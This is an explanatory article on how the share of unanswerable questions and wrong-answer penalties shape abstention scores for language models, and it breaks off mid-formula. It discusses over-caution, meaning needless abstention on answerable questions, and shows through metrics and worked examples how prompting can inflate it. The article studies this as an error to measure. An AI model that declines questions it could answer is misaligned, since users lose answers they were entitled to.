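# How the share of unanswerable questions in a benchmark changes measured abstention and over-caution

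## Answerable questions, unanswerable questions and the two kinds of error

Many tests of language models consist of a passage followed by questions about it. SQuAD 2.0, a large test set of this kind built on Wikipedia articles, includes a passage that says the Victoria Department of Education funds and runs public schools in the Australian state of Victoria. One question is "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?" Another is "What organization runs the waste management in Victoria?" The passage contains nothing on waste, so the right response to the second question is to decline, but the department is a tempting wrong answer because it is an organization in Victoria. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019) give this pair as an example. They found 20,240 such pairs in SQuAD 2.0 by matching questions that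 share a span of text that answers one question and only seems to answer the other.

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". A model can err by answering a question it should have declined or by declining a question that has an answer. It can avoid the first error entirely by declining everything, and the second by answering everything, so a test has to count both. Those counts depend on the questions in the test. How much of a model's measured caution comes from the model, and how much from the share of unanswerable questions and the penalty for a wrong answer? If the test's make-up has a large effect, what share of its questions should be unanswerable?

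Models also refuse some requests because an answer might do harm, but those refusals are not the subject here. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, covers them separately, under the heading of human values and with their own datasets.

### Five outcomes

A model can answer an answerable question correctly, answer it incorrectly or abstain. An unanswerable question has no correct answer, so the model can only answer or abstain. Wen and colleagues number these five outcomes N1 to N5, and the table below keeps their numbering. The counts in brackets are for an invented model on an invented test of 100 questions, 60 answerable and 40 unanswerable.

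| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable item | N1 (39) | N2 (9) | N3 (12) |
| Unanswerable item | impossible | N4 (10) | N5 (30) |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells, and N is the total number of items. The last column gives the values for the always-abstain policy, a hypothetical model that declines every question and so puts all 60 answerable items in N3 and all 40 unanswerable items in N5.

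| Measure | Formula | Invented model | Always-abstain policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unanswerable items (π) | (N4 + N5) / N | 40% | 40% |
| Abstention recall | N5 / (N4 + N5) | 75% | 100% |
| Over-abstention rate | N3 / (N1 + N2 + N3) | 20% | 100% |
| Abstention precision | N5 / (N3 + N5) | 71% | 40% |
| Abstention F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 73% | 57% |
| Coverage | (N1 + N2 + N4) / N | 58% | 0% |

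Abstention recall is the fraction of unanswerable items on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the fraction of answerable items on which it abstains. Abstention precision is the fraction of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable items. Coverage is the fraction of all items that the model answers, correctly or not.

The always-abstain policy is a useful baseline because it requires no skill. Its recall is perfect, and its precision equals the share of unanswerable items. On the invented test, its F1 is 57%, which looks respectable even though the policy ignores the content of every question. Only the over-abstention rate and the coverage show how poor the policy is.

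Papers define these terms differently. Wen and colleagues define abstention recall as N5 / (N2 + N4 + N5), which includes wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator. This lowers the invented model's recall from 75% to 61%. The definition is defensible, since a model that was about to be wrong would have done better to decline, but it makes recall depend partly on general knowledge. If the model learned the answers to the nine answerable questions it got wrong, its recall would rise to 75% even if it treated unanswerable questions exactly as before. The narrower definition, N5 / (N4 + N5), avoids this. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use it in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* and call it "unanswerable accuracy". They report it beside an abstention rate, the share of all items on which the model declines, which equals 100% minus the coverage.

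### Unanswerable items and unknown items

A question is unanswerable only if it has no correct answer in the given text or in the world, so declining is right for every model. An unknown question has an answer that a particular model does not know. Declining it may be right for that model but wrong for another.

Whether a question is answerable depends on what the test allows the model to use. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, asked paid writers for questions that were impossible to answer from a given paragraph alone. One example is "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" The paragraph mentions researchers who concluded in 2011 that a variant of this bacterium caused the Black Death, but it doesn't name the discoverer. A language model may have learned from its training data that Alexandre Yersin discovered it in 1894, but the test would mark that correct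 answer wrong. This is fair if the instructions confine the model to the passage, but less so if they don't.

If a test supplies no passage, an unanswerable question has to be one that no information in the world could answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) mentions impossible questions and unlisted birthdays. An unlisted birthday is a borderline case because the person was born on some date. But if no source gives that date, no model can do better than guess, so for scoring the question belongs with the unanswerable ones.

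A question about a birthday is answerable if the date appears somewhere, even if a particular model doesn't know it. In an earlier version of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The question is therefore an unknown item for DeepSeek-V3, but a model whose training data included the date should answer it.

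Test sets contain different kinds of unanswerable questions. Among the sets that Wen and colleagues list, MuSiQue asks questions that require several steps of reasoning, and its makers created unanswerable items by removing the paragraphs that support the answer. Those items stay unanswerable however good models become. PUQA asks about scientific papers from 2023, which appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so its items were unknown to those models. A later model may have been trained on the papers, and then abstaining on the same question, once correct, becomes a failure.

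This makes unknown items harder to score. An evaluator can label an item "unanswerable" once for all models, but to label it unknown, they have to find out what each model knows, and a wrong answer is only indirect evidence of that. The over-abstention rate counts every abstention on an answerable item as a fault, whether or not the model knew the answer. In cell N3, ten of the invented model's 12 abstentions could have been on questions it would have got wrong, and most users would call those ten prudent. The 20% rate is therefore an upper limit on needless caution, and it can be well above the true figure when the answerable questions are hard.

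Some tests merge the two kinds. In Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions, Madhusudhan and colleagues made half the items unanswerable by replacing the correct option with a plausible wrong one. Every item also includes the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". A model will choose this option whether it has ruled out all the others or can't determine the answer. On the unanswerable half, the choice gets full credit in either case. On the answerable half, it could be an admission of ignorance or a false claim that no option is right, and both are scored the same way.

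### The penalty for a wrong answer

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, where λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining brings 0 for certain, so answering pays when p − λ(1 − p) > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, or

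p > t, where t = λ / (1 + λ).

The quantity t is the answering threshold, which is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 3 and 0.9 at λ = 9. An evaluator who wants answers only above a confidence t should set the penalty at λ = t / (1 − t). (Kalai and colleagues misprinted the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 in their 2025 version. Their own formula gives 3, and so does the 2026 article.) At λ = 0 the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The score at λ = 0 is plain accuracy, which most benchmarks report.

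The rule long predates language models. Chow treated the recognition of printed characters as a problem of minimising expected risk in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), and in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) he described an optimum rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates Chow's cost-based model, in which the system should abstain when the expected risk of a prediction exceeds the cost of rejection. If an error costs 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection d, the expected risk of answering is 1 − p, so the system should reject when 1 − p > d. Subtracting each of the scores above from 1 and dividing by 1 + λ gives costs of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and 1 / (1 + λ), which is 1 − t, for an abstention.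 The two rules are therefore the same, with d = 1 − t. With a penalty of 3, an abstention costs a quarter as much as an error.

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates of p contain errors. This is a practical concern for language models. When Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule into the prompts of four leading models, all four scored below zero, the score for always abstaining, at penalties of 3 and 9 unless the researchers added a check for consistency between repeated answers.

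A benchmark can include the threshold in the prompt or use it only for scoring. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) states λ and all three payoffs in the model's prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that look up documents before they answer, gives the products only the questions and applies a penalty of 4, hence a threshold of 0.8, when scoring the answers. Its scores therefore measure how cautious each product is as shipped, and a low score does not necessarily mean that the product would ignore a stated penalty.

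### Two conventions for a right abstention

In the derivation, every abstention scored 0 points, including a correct one on an unanswerable question. Many tests score abstentions differently. Rajpurkar and colleagues specify that in SQuAD 2.0, an abstention on an unanswerable question earns 1 point and any other response earns 0. The two conventions compare as follows.

| Outcome | One-point convention | Zero-point convention |
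|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right (N1) | 1 | 1 |
| Answerable, wrong (N2) | 0 | −λ |
| Answerable, abstained (N3) | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable, answered (N4) | 0 | −λ |
| Unanswerable, abstained (N5) | 1 | 0 |

Under the one-point convention, the invented model scores 39 + 30 = 69 points out of 100 and the always-abstain policy scores 40. Under the zero-point convention with λ = 1, which yields the net score (the fraction of right answers minus the fraction of wrong ones), the model scores 39 − 19 = 20 points and the policy scores 0. With λ = 3, the same replies give the model 39 − 57 = −18 points, while the policy still scores 0.

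The conventions also differ on answerable questions that a model is unlikely to get right. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to a question being answerable but has only a one-in-ten chance of answering it correctly. If a correct abstention earns one point and errors carry no penalty, the model should guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining on an answerable question earns nothing. If abstention earns zero points and errors are penalised with λ = 1, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, so the model should abstain. The one-point convention therefore rewards abstention when a question has no answer, but gives a model no reason to abstain when it is merely unlikely to answer correctly.

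A rubric can award points for abstaining and still belong to the zero-point family. Kalai and colleagues give a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for any abstention, whether or not the question has an answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t makes the scores for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer 1, 0 and −λ again. At t = 0.75, for instance, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3.

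## How each score changes with the share of unanswerable questions

Neither scoring convention specifies what share of a test's questions are unanswerable, and that share can determine which of two models scores higher. The example here uses two hypothetical models, each with fixed rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on answerable questions, and a fixed abstention recall on unanswerable ones.

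| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on answerable items (c) | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong answers on answerable items (w) | 15% | 5% |
| Over-abstention rate (a) | 5% | 35% |
| Abstention recall (r) | 40% | 90% |

Model A answers nearly every question. Model B declines about a third of the answerable questions and nine in ten of the unanswerable ones. B is right on 92% of the answerable questions it answers, compared with 84% for A.

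### Accuracy with right abstentions credited

Under the one-point convention, a model earns points on a fraction c of the answerable items, which make up 1 − π of the test, and on a fraction r of the unanswerable ones, which make up π. Its accuracy is therefore

(1 − π)c + πr.

For A this comes to 0.80 − 0.40π, and for B to 0.60 + 0.30π. A's accuracy falls as unanswerable items replace answerable ones, and B's rises. The two lines meet where 0.20 = 0.70π, which is at π = 2/7, or about 29%. A leads below that share and B above it. Whenever one model has more right answers and the other has better recall, the crossing point is

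π* = (c_A − c_B) / [(c_A − c_B) + (r_B − r_A)].

The next table gives the accuracy at several shares, together with abstention precision and abstention F1.

| Share of unanswerable items | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 60% | 7% | 3% | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 76% | 63% | 47% | 22% | 43% | 36% |
| 20% | 72% | 66% | 67% | 39% | 50% | 55% |
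| 30% | 68% | 69% | 77% | 52% | 53% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 89% | 72% | 55% | 80% |
| 80% | 48% | 84% | 97% | 91% | 57% | 91% |

Policies that abstain on every question or answer every question do well at opposite ends of the range. The always-abstain policy has an accuracy of exactly π, so it overtakes A at a share of 57% and B at 86%. Now suppose that A answers every question, including the 5% of answerable items it used to decline, and gets two in five of those right. This always-answer policy has c = 82% and r = 0. It beats A at shares below about 5%, and it beats both models on a test with no unanswerable items. Provost and Fawcett describe the general case in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. When one class outnumbers another by 999 to 1, a rule that always names the common class is 99.9% accurate.

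*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that anyone who reports plain accuracy implicitly assumes that the test's class shares will also hold in practice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) adds two more assumptions, that both kinds of error are equally harmful and that the people affected agree on the trade-off. Evaluators who build an abstention test from whatever questions are available usually haven't established that any of these assumptions hold.

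### Precision and F1

Of all the items in a test, a fraction πr are right abstentions and a fraction (1 − π)a are needless ones. Abstention precision is therefore

πr / [πr + (1 − π)a].

On a test of 1,000 items, half of them unanswerable, A makes 200 right abstentions and 25 needless ones, so its precision is 89%. If only 100 of the 1,000 items are unanswerable, A makes 40 right abstentions and 45 needless ones, and its precision is 47%. A abstains on 40% of unanswerable items and 5% of answerable ones in both tests, but a reader who saw only the second precision figure might conclude that it abstains almost at random.

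The formula is easier to use as a ratio of right abstentions to needless ones. If P is the precision,

P / (1 − P) = [π / (1 − π)] × (r / a).

The first factor on the right depends only on the test, and the second depends only on the model. The ratio r/a is 8 for A and about 2.6 for B, so A has the higher precision at every share. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) derives the same dependence for classifiers in general. It also mentions an earlier remedy, "normalized precision", which uses one standard class ratio for every comparison.

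A model that abstains at random has r = a, so its precision equals π. A published precision therefore means little unless the share of unanswerable questions is also given. *RevisitQA* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its benchmark has 2,577 questions about short videos, and for 26.2% of them the footage shown so far does not settle the answer. The median abstention precision across 22 models was 44.3%, which is better than chance but corresponds to an r/a of only about 2.2 in the formula above. A model with that ratio would have a precision of 69% if half the questions were unanswerable and about 11% if 5% were.

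F1 inherits this dependence from precision. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) writes it out for any class share. In the notation used here it becomes

F1 = 2πr / [πr + (1 − π)a + π].

Setting the two models' values equal gives

(1 − π) / π = (r_B − r_A) / (r_A·a_B − r_B·a_A) = 0.5 / 0.095,

so the order flips at π ≈ 16%. Accuracy flips at 29%. On a test with a share of 20%, then, A leads by accuracy, 72% to 66%, and B leads by F1, 55% to 50%, on the very same replies.

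The always-abstain policy has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), which is 67% on a half-unanswerable test, compared with 55% for A. Its F1 passes A's when 37% of the questions are unanswerable and B's at 85%. F1 also doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right, so A's score would be the same even if all its answers to answerable questions were wrong.

This change in ranking is a known problem outside language models. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek et al., 2020) plots the F1 of two classifiers against the share of positive cases and shows that their ranking depends on that share. Brabec et al. warn that a researcher could pick the share at which a favoured method wins, and they recommend publishing the whole curve instead of a single number.

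Recall is independent of the share of unanswerable questions only under the narrow definition. Wen and colleagues' wider definition also counts wrong answers to answerable questions, so recall changes with the share. Under that definition, A's recall is 35% when 50% of the questions are unanswerable and 17% when 10% are. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider definition, so its F1 scores depend on the share through both precision and recall.

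### Adding a penalty for wrong answers

Under the zero-point convention, a model loses λ on each answerable item it gets wrong and on each unanswerable item it answers. Its average score is

(1 − π)(c − λw) − λπ(1 − r).

For A this is (1 − π)(0.80 − 0.15λ) − 0.6λπ, and for B it is (1 − π)(0.60 − 0.05λ) − 0.1λπ. The two are equal at

π* = (0.2 − 0.1λ) / (0.2 + 0.4λ).

The numbers in this formula come from the differences between A's and B's answers. On 100 answerable items, A gives 30 more answers than B, a net increase of 20 right and 10 wrong. On 100 unanswerable items, it gives 50 more, all wrong. At λ = 2, the 10 extra wrong answers cancel the 20 extra right ones, so the models tie on a test with no unanswerable items, and adding any puts B ahead.

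The always-abstain policy scores 0, so a model beats it only when the model's score is positive. B's score is positive when π is below (0.6 − 0.05λ) / (0.6 + 0.05λ). The table shows which of the three ranks first.

| Penalty (λ) | A is best | B is best | Always abstaining is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at any share below 100% | never | never |
| 0.5 | below 37.5% | 37.5% to 92% | above 92% |
| 1 | below 17% | 17% to 85% | above 85% |
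| 2 | tied with B at 0% | up to 71% | above 71% |
| 3 | never | up to 60% | above 60% |
| 9 | never | up to 14% | above 14% |

Among A, B and the always-abstain policy, A scores highest at every share when the penalty λ is 0. As λ rises, A leads only at lower shares, and by λ = 2 it no longer leads at any. The always-abstain policy leads at high shares and, once λ exceeds 12, at every share. B leads at the remaining shares. The always-answer policy described earlier would replace A as the leader in some cases where the penalty is low. It beats A at every share below 100% when λ = 0, below about 30% when λ = 0.1, and only below about 2% when λ = 0.5. Above λ = 2/3 it never beats A, because its few extra answers lose more points than they gain.

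Older work on classifiers combines class share and error cost into one variable. Provost and Fawcett showed that the ranking of two-class classifiers depends on the product of the class ratio and the error-cost ratio. Their example has five negative cases for every positive one. If both errors cost the same, the product is 5, and if a missed positive costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, it is 1/5. *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006) describes the cost curve, a plot that Holte developed with Drummond on this principle. It represents class share and error cost as a single unknown between 0 and 1, and each classifier appears as a straight line. On a set of Japanese credit data, the lines for a full decision tree and a tree with a single split crossed at about 0.45. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) calls the combined quantity "skew".

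If a failure on an unanswerable item counts k times as much as a failure on an answerable one, A and B tie where k × π / (1 − π) = 0.4. They tie at a share of about 29% when both kinds of failure count equally, and at about 9% when failures on unanswerable items count four times as much. An evaluator can therefore reproduce the effect of adding unanswerable items by giving more weight to the existing ones. The penalty λ can't be combined with the share in this way, because it also applies to wrong answers on answerable items, so readers need both the share and the penalty to interpret a score.

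### Measures that do not depend on the mix

The rates in the first table do not change with the share of unanswerable questions, as Brabec and colleagues note for true- and false-positive rates generally. Madhusudhan and colleagues report two of these rates, the fraction of answerable questions answered correctly and abstention recall. One rate is not enough, even though it is stable, because a policy that always abstains has perfect abstention recall. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses abstention recall as its headline figure and reports precision and F1 only in an appendix.

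Systems are harder to rank by two rates than by one score, because one system may be better on the first rate and another on the second. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Balanced Accuracy*, which is about choosing a judge. A judge is a model or person that labels other models' replies, for example as breaking a policy or not. They recommend balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the success rates on the two classes.

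Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two success rates, c and r. It doesn't depend on the test's share of unanswerable questions because it always gives the answerable and unanswerable groups half the weight each. It is 60% for A and 75% for B, the same as their accuracies at π = 50%. On a test where 10% of the items are unanswerable, this average counts each unanswerable item nine times as heavily as an answerable one.

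One case from Collot and colleagues shows how much this matters. Two judges label 1,000 replies, of which 8.3% are violations. The first judge finds 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless replies, while the second finds 57% and clears 92%. Balanced accuracy is 81% for the first and 75% for the second, and Collot and colleagues conclude that the first is the better judge. But the first makes 153 errors on that set and the second makes 105. They would make the same number of errors if about 27% of the replies were violations.

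The paper has a good reason to use balanced accuracy. If a fraction x of a model's replies really are violations, a judge with true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR will report a fraction TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x). The judge therefore shrinks a true difference between two models by the factor TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy picked out the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, plain accuracy 67.5% and F1 61.7%. Equal weights suit a judge because its task is to detect differences in how often something happens. A model that answers questions has a different task. Its J is r − a, and a high J means that its total number of abstentions closely tracks the number of unanswerable questions. This reflects the model's discernment, but it doesn't measure whether a needless abstention is as harmful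 as a fabricated answer. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, similarly recommends expected cost over balanced accuracy where the evaluator wants to set the class shares explicitly.

A second way to combine the rates is their harmonic mean, H = 2cr / (c + r). Zhong and colleagues rank their 22 video models by H because a model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0. Random choice with the best possible rate of abstention scores only 26.8%. The models' order by H is almost unrelated to their order by answerable accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.06).

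H also weights the two rates, and the weights vary from model to model. For small improvements, one point of recall raises H as much as (c/r)² points of right answers. At A's rates that is four points, the same trade-off as accuracy on a test with 80% unanswerable items. At B's rates it is 0.44 points, the same as with 31% unanswerable items. H therefore rises most when the lower rate improves. That may be a sensible incentive for developers, but it doesn't describe any one user's losses. Models with nearly equal H can also have opposite strengths. In RevisitQA, GLM-4.1V-9B answers 42.2% of answerable questions correctly and declines 72.1% of unanswerable ones, for an H of 50.7%. Qwen3.5-4B has rates of 67.7% and 40.6%, for an H of 50.0%.

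Balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean can rank the same results in opposite orders. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes images, on questions that the image does not always settle. They compared the plain model with one whose prompt encourages abstention and one whose internal activations they adjusted. They report the two rates and the harmonic mean, and the balanced accuracy below is the average of their two rates.

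| Version of the model | Answerable items right | Unanswerable items declined | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 11.5% |
| Adjusted activations | 31.5% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Always-abstain policy | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The prompted model has the highest balanced accuracy of the three, even though it answers almost no questions and does no better than the always-abstain policy. Its harmonic mean is the lowest. Neither score depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the test, so that independence is not a reason to trust one over the other.

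A third option is paired accuracy, where the evaluator makes an unanswerable twin of each question and gives credit only if the model answers the original correctly and declines the twin. The share of unanswerable questions is 50% by design, and a model that always answers or always declines scores 0. The score also measures how often both successes fall on the same pair, which the separate rates don't show. With its separate rates unchanged, A could get anywhere between 20% and 40% of its pairs right, and B between 50% and 60%. On one part of a paired image benchmark, Hasanov and colleagues found that the plain LLaVA model got 81.1% of the originals and 32.3% of the twins right, but only 24.6% of the pairs. Choosing this score means giving no credit for half a pair, so a model that answers the original correctly and then invents an answer to the twin gets the same zero as one that fails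 both.

Reporting the rates separately is the only way to avoid choosing a weight, but it leaves some pairs of models, such as A and B, without an overall order because each model is better on one rate. If one model has both more right answers and higher recall, it leads on accuracy, balanced accuracy and harmonic mean at every share of unanswerable questions. If it also gives fewer wrong answers, it leads at every penalty too.

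### Re-weighting published rates

Separate rates also let a reader calculate the score a model would have had on a different mix of questions, without running it again. For accuracy, the reader puts the published c and r into (1 − π)c + πr and sets π to the new share of unanswerable questions.

Results from Wilcox and colleagues suggest that changing the share of unanswerable questions can reverse the ranking of two current models. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers, once with the right option present and once with a wrong option in its place, so half the questions were unanswerable. ChatGPT Astra declined 74.1% of the unanswerable questions, and its median accuracy, with right abstentions credited, was 54.1%. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined 2.1%, and its accuracy was 29.8%. At a share of 50%, accuracy is (c + r) / 2, where c is the rate of right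 answers on answerable questions and r is the rate of abstention on unanswerable ones. That puts c at about 34% for Astra and about 58% for Sol. At a share of 10%, Astra's accuracy would be about 38% and Sol's about 52%. Sol would score higher at shares below roughly 25%, and Astra would score higher above that. These values are approximate because the accuracies are medians over three trials, while the abstention rates pool all three. No domain expert has checked the questions, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for ranking the models.

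*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) gives a formula for adjusting precision from a share of π_test to a share of π_new. It multiplies the number of right abstentions by π_new / π_test and the number of needless ones by (1 − π_new) / (1 − π_test), then calculates precision from the adjusted counts. The invented model in the previous section made 30 right and 12 needless abstentions when 40% of the questions were unanswerable, which gives a precision of 71%. At a share of 10%, the counts become 7.5 and 18, and precision drops to 29%.

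Sometimes a paper gives precision, recall and the share but not the over-abstention rate. The reader can then recover it as

a = r × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − P) / P].

With the RevisitQA medians (recall 30.3%, precision 44.3%, share 26.2%), this gives an over-caution rate of 13.5%, close to the median of 13.1% that Zhong and colleagues report directly. You can't recover this rate from an F1 or accuracy score alone, because one number cannot determine two rates.

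Brabec changed his advice on building tests. In 2018 he and Machlica wrote that a test set should resemble the true distribution as closely as possible, with adjustment as a fallback. The 2020 paper rejects matching the real share as a goal and recommends building a test that measures both rates with small errors, then calculating the result for any share of interest. The later advice is stronger because a test with very few items of one kind measures the rate for that kind badly, and adjusting the results afterwards doesn't fix this.

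Re-weighting assumes that the rates for answerable and unanswerable questions stay the same as their shares change. Holte warned that cost curves do not cover shifts within a class, and for abstention such shifts are large. In RevisitQA, the median model declined 62.3% of the unanswerable questions about poor-quality footage but only 26.6% of those about moments the camera never showed. Two tests with the same share of unanswerable questions can therefore give very different recalls if those questions are of different kinds. Re-weighting also assumes that a model's behavior doesn't depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

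### How many answerable items a test needs

A rate measured on few items is imprecise, and in a test made mostly of unanswerable questions that rate is over-abstention. If the true rate is a and the test has n answerable items, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √[a(1 − a) / n].

For a true rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 8 points on 50 items and about 2 points on 1,000. If 95% of the questions in a 1,000-question test are unanswerable, only 50 can measure over-caution. On those 50, a model that needlessly declines one answerable question in ten could easily have a measured rate of 2% or 18%.

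Re-weighting carries this error into precision. Suppose a model's recall is 80%, its true over-abstention rate is 10%, and the reader wants its precision when 10% of questions are unanswerable. The true precision is 47%. With 50 answerable items, the over-abstention range of 2% to 18% gives a precision range of 33% to 82%. With 1,000 items, the precision range is 43% to 53%. Brabec and colleagues prove that, at any share, the error in precision is at most the larger of the relative errors in recall and over-abstention. For a true over-abstention rate of 10%, the relative error is about 83% on 50 items and 19% on 1,000.

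Very low rates have the largest relative uncertainty. In the Arctic test, Sol needlessly abstained in 0.2% of its replies to answerable questions, or about one reply in 582. It abstained in 2.1% of its replies on the unanswerable version, or about 12 replies. Those counts give a precision of 57% when re-weighted to a 10% share of unanswerable questions. One more needless abstention would have lowered the precision to 40%, and one fewer would have raised it to 100%.

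A model's replies to the same question tend to be alike, so those 582 replies give less precision than replies to 582 different questions would. Wilcox and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole questions to compute their intervals. Claude Sonnet 5's abstention rate was 2.5 points higher when the right option was missing (95% interval −1.7 to 6.9). Only two of the eight models showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple testing. Measuring a true over-abstention rate of 10% to within 2 points requires about 860 different answerable questions.

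## Why the right amount of caution depends on the mix

Re-weighting a published score treats a model's rates as fixed, but the rates that give the highest score change with the share of unanswerable questions. A model tuned for the highest score on a test where half the questions have no answer should decline some questions that it should answer if only a tenth had none.

### Bayes' rule applied to answerability

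Anything a model can detect in a question or its passage, such as an odd phrase or a missing name, is evidence about whether the question has an answer. The evidence ratio L measures how much more common that evidence is among unanswerable questions than among answerable ones:

L = P(evidence | unanswerable) / P(evidence | answerable).

If u is the probability that this particular question is unanswerable, Bayes' rule gives its odds as

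u / (1 − u) = L × π / (1 − π).

The formula for abstention precision in the previous section has the same form, with the model's own abstention as the evidence.

Suppose a model correctly estimates a 20% chance that a question is unanswerable on a test where π = 10%. The odds for the question are 1/4 and the odds for the test are 1/9, so L = (1/4)/(1/9) = 2.25. On a test where π = 50%, the odds for the test are 1, so the odds for the question are 2.25, a probability of about 69%.

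The model can be right only if the question has an answer and the model finds it. Suppose it finds the answer to 90% of answerable questions of this kind. Its chance of being right is then 0.9 × 0.80 = 72% on the first test and 0.9 × 0.31, or about 28%, on the second. At λ = 1 the answering threshold is 50%, so the model should answer on the first test and abstain on the second. The switch comes when about 44% of the questions are unanswerable. At λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the model should abstain on both.

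To put the same case in whole questions, suppose the evidence is a cue that appears in 45% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones, and the model gets 90% of answerable questions right whether or not the cue is present. On a test of 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable, 225 questions have the cue, and answering them gives 162 right answers and 63 wrong ones. If 500 are unanswerable, 325 questions have the cue, and answering them gives 90 right and 235 wrong. Questions without the cue are worth answering on both tests. The total points at λ = 1 are as follows.

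| Policy | 10% unanswerable | 50% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 620 | −100 |
| Decline only questions with the cue | 521 | 45 |

A model given the mix would use the first policy on the first test and the second policy on the second. Its abstention recall would rise from 0% to 45% and its over-abstention rate from 0% to 20%.

The mix matters less when the evidence is strong. With L = 100, the question is 92% likely to be unanswerable if 10% of the test's questions are unanswerable, and 99% likely if 50% are, so the model should decline it on both tests.

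### What a change of share does to measured calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 72% of the answers it gives with 72% confidence are right. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) points out that calibration errors are defined with respect to a data distribution, so a model can be well calibrated on one set of questions and poorly calibrated on another. A model that gives 72% confidence on every question with the cue is perfectly calibrated for those questions on the first test. On the second test, only 28% of the same answers are right, and the model looks overconfident by about 44 points.

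The reverse happens to a model tuned to the second test. It gives a confidence of 28% on questions with the cue and declines them. An evaluator using the first test would call it over-cautious, because it declines 225 questions there, including 162 it would have got right, and finishes 99 points behind a model that answers everything.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulated data in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* to show that even a perfect predictor has this problem. They generated points from two equally common classes and calculated the exact probability that each point belonged to class 1. When they raised the share of class 1 to 80% without changing the distribution within each class, the original probabilities were no longer calibrated. By Bayes' rule, a point with a probability of 50% before the change has a probability of 80%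 after it.

When the share of unanswerable questions changes, a model's stated confidence isn't enough to work out how much that confidence should change. A model could be 72% confident of answering correctly because it sees an 80% chance that the question has an answer and a 90% chance of getting it right if it does. It could also be certain that the question has an answer and have a 72% chance of knowing it. If the share of unanswerable questions rises from 10% to 50%, the model's confidence should fall to 28% in the first case and stay at 72% in the second. An evaluator who wants to adjust for the mix therefore needs the model to give both the probability that the question is answerable and the probability that it will answer correctly if so.

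Calibration can also improve without the model getting better at telling questions apart. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared two prompts for estimating the chance that a piece of work had succeeded, a standard one and one that told the model to look for faults. When successes are rare, a uniform drop in confidence automatically improves calibration, and for the GPT model this was the fault-finding prompt's only effect. Rescaling the standard estimates afterwards gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the fault-finding prompt. On a test with many unanswerable questions, a prompt that urges caution could improve calibration in the same way.

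### Correcting for a known change of share

If the share changes from π_old to π_new and both are known, the corrected probability is

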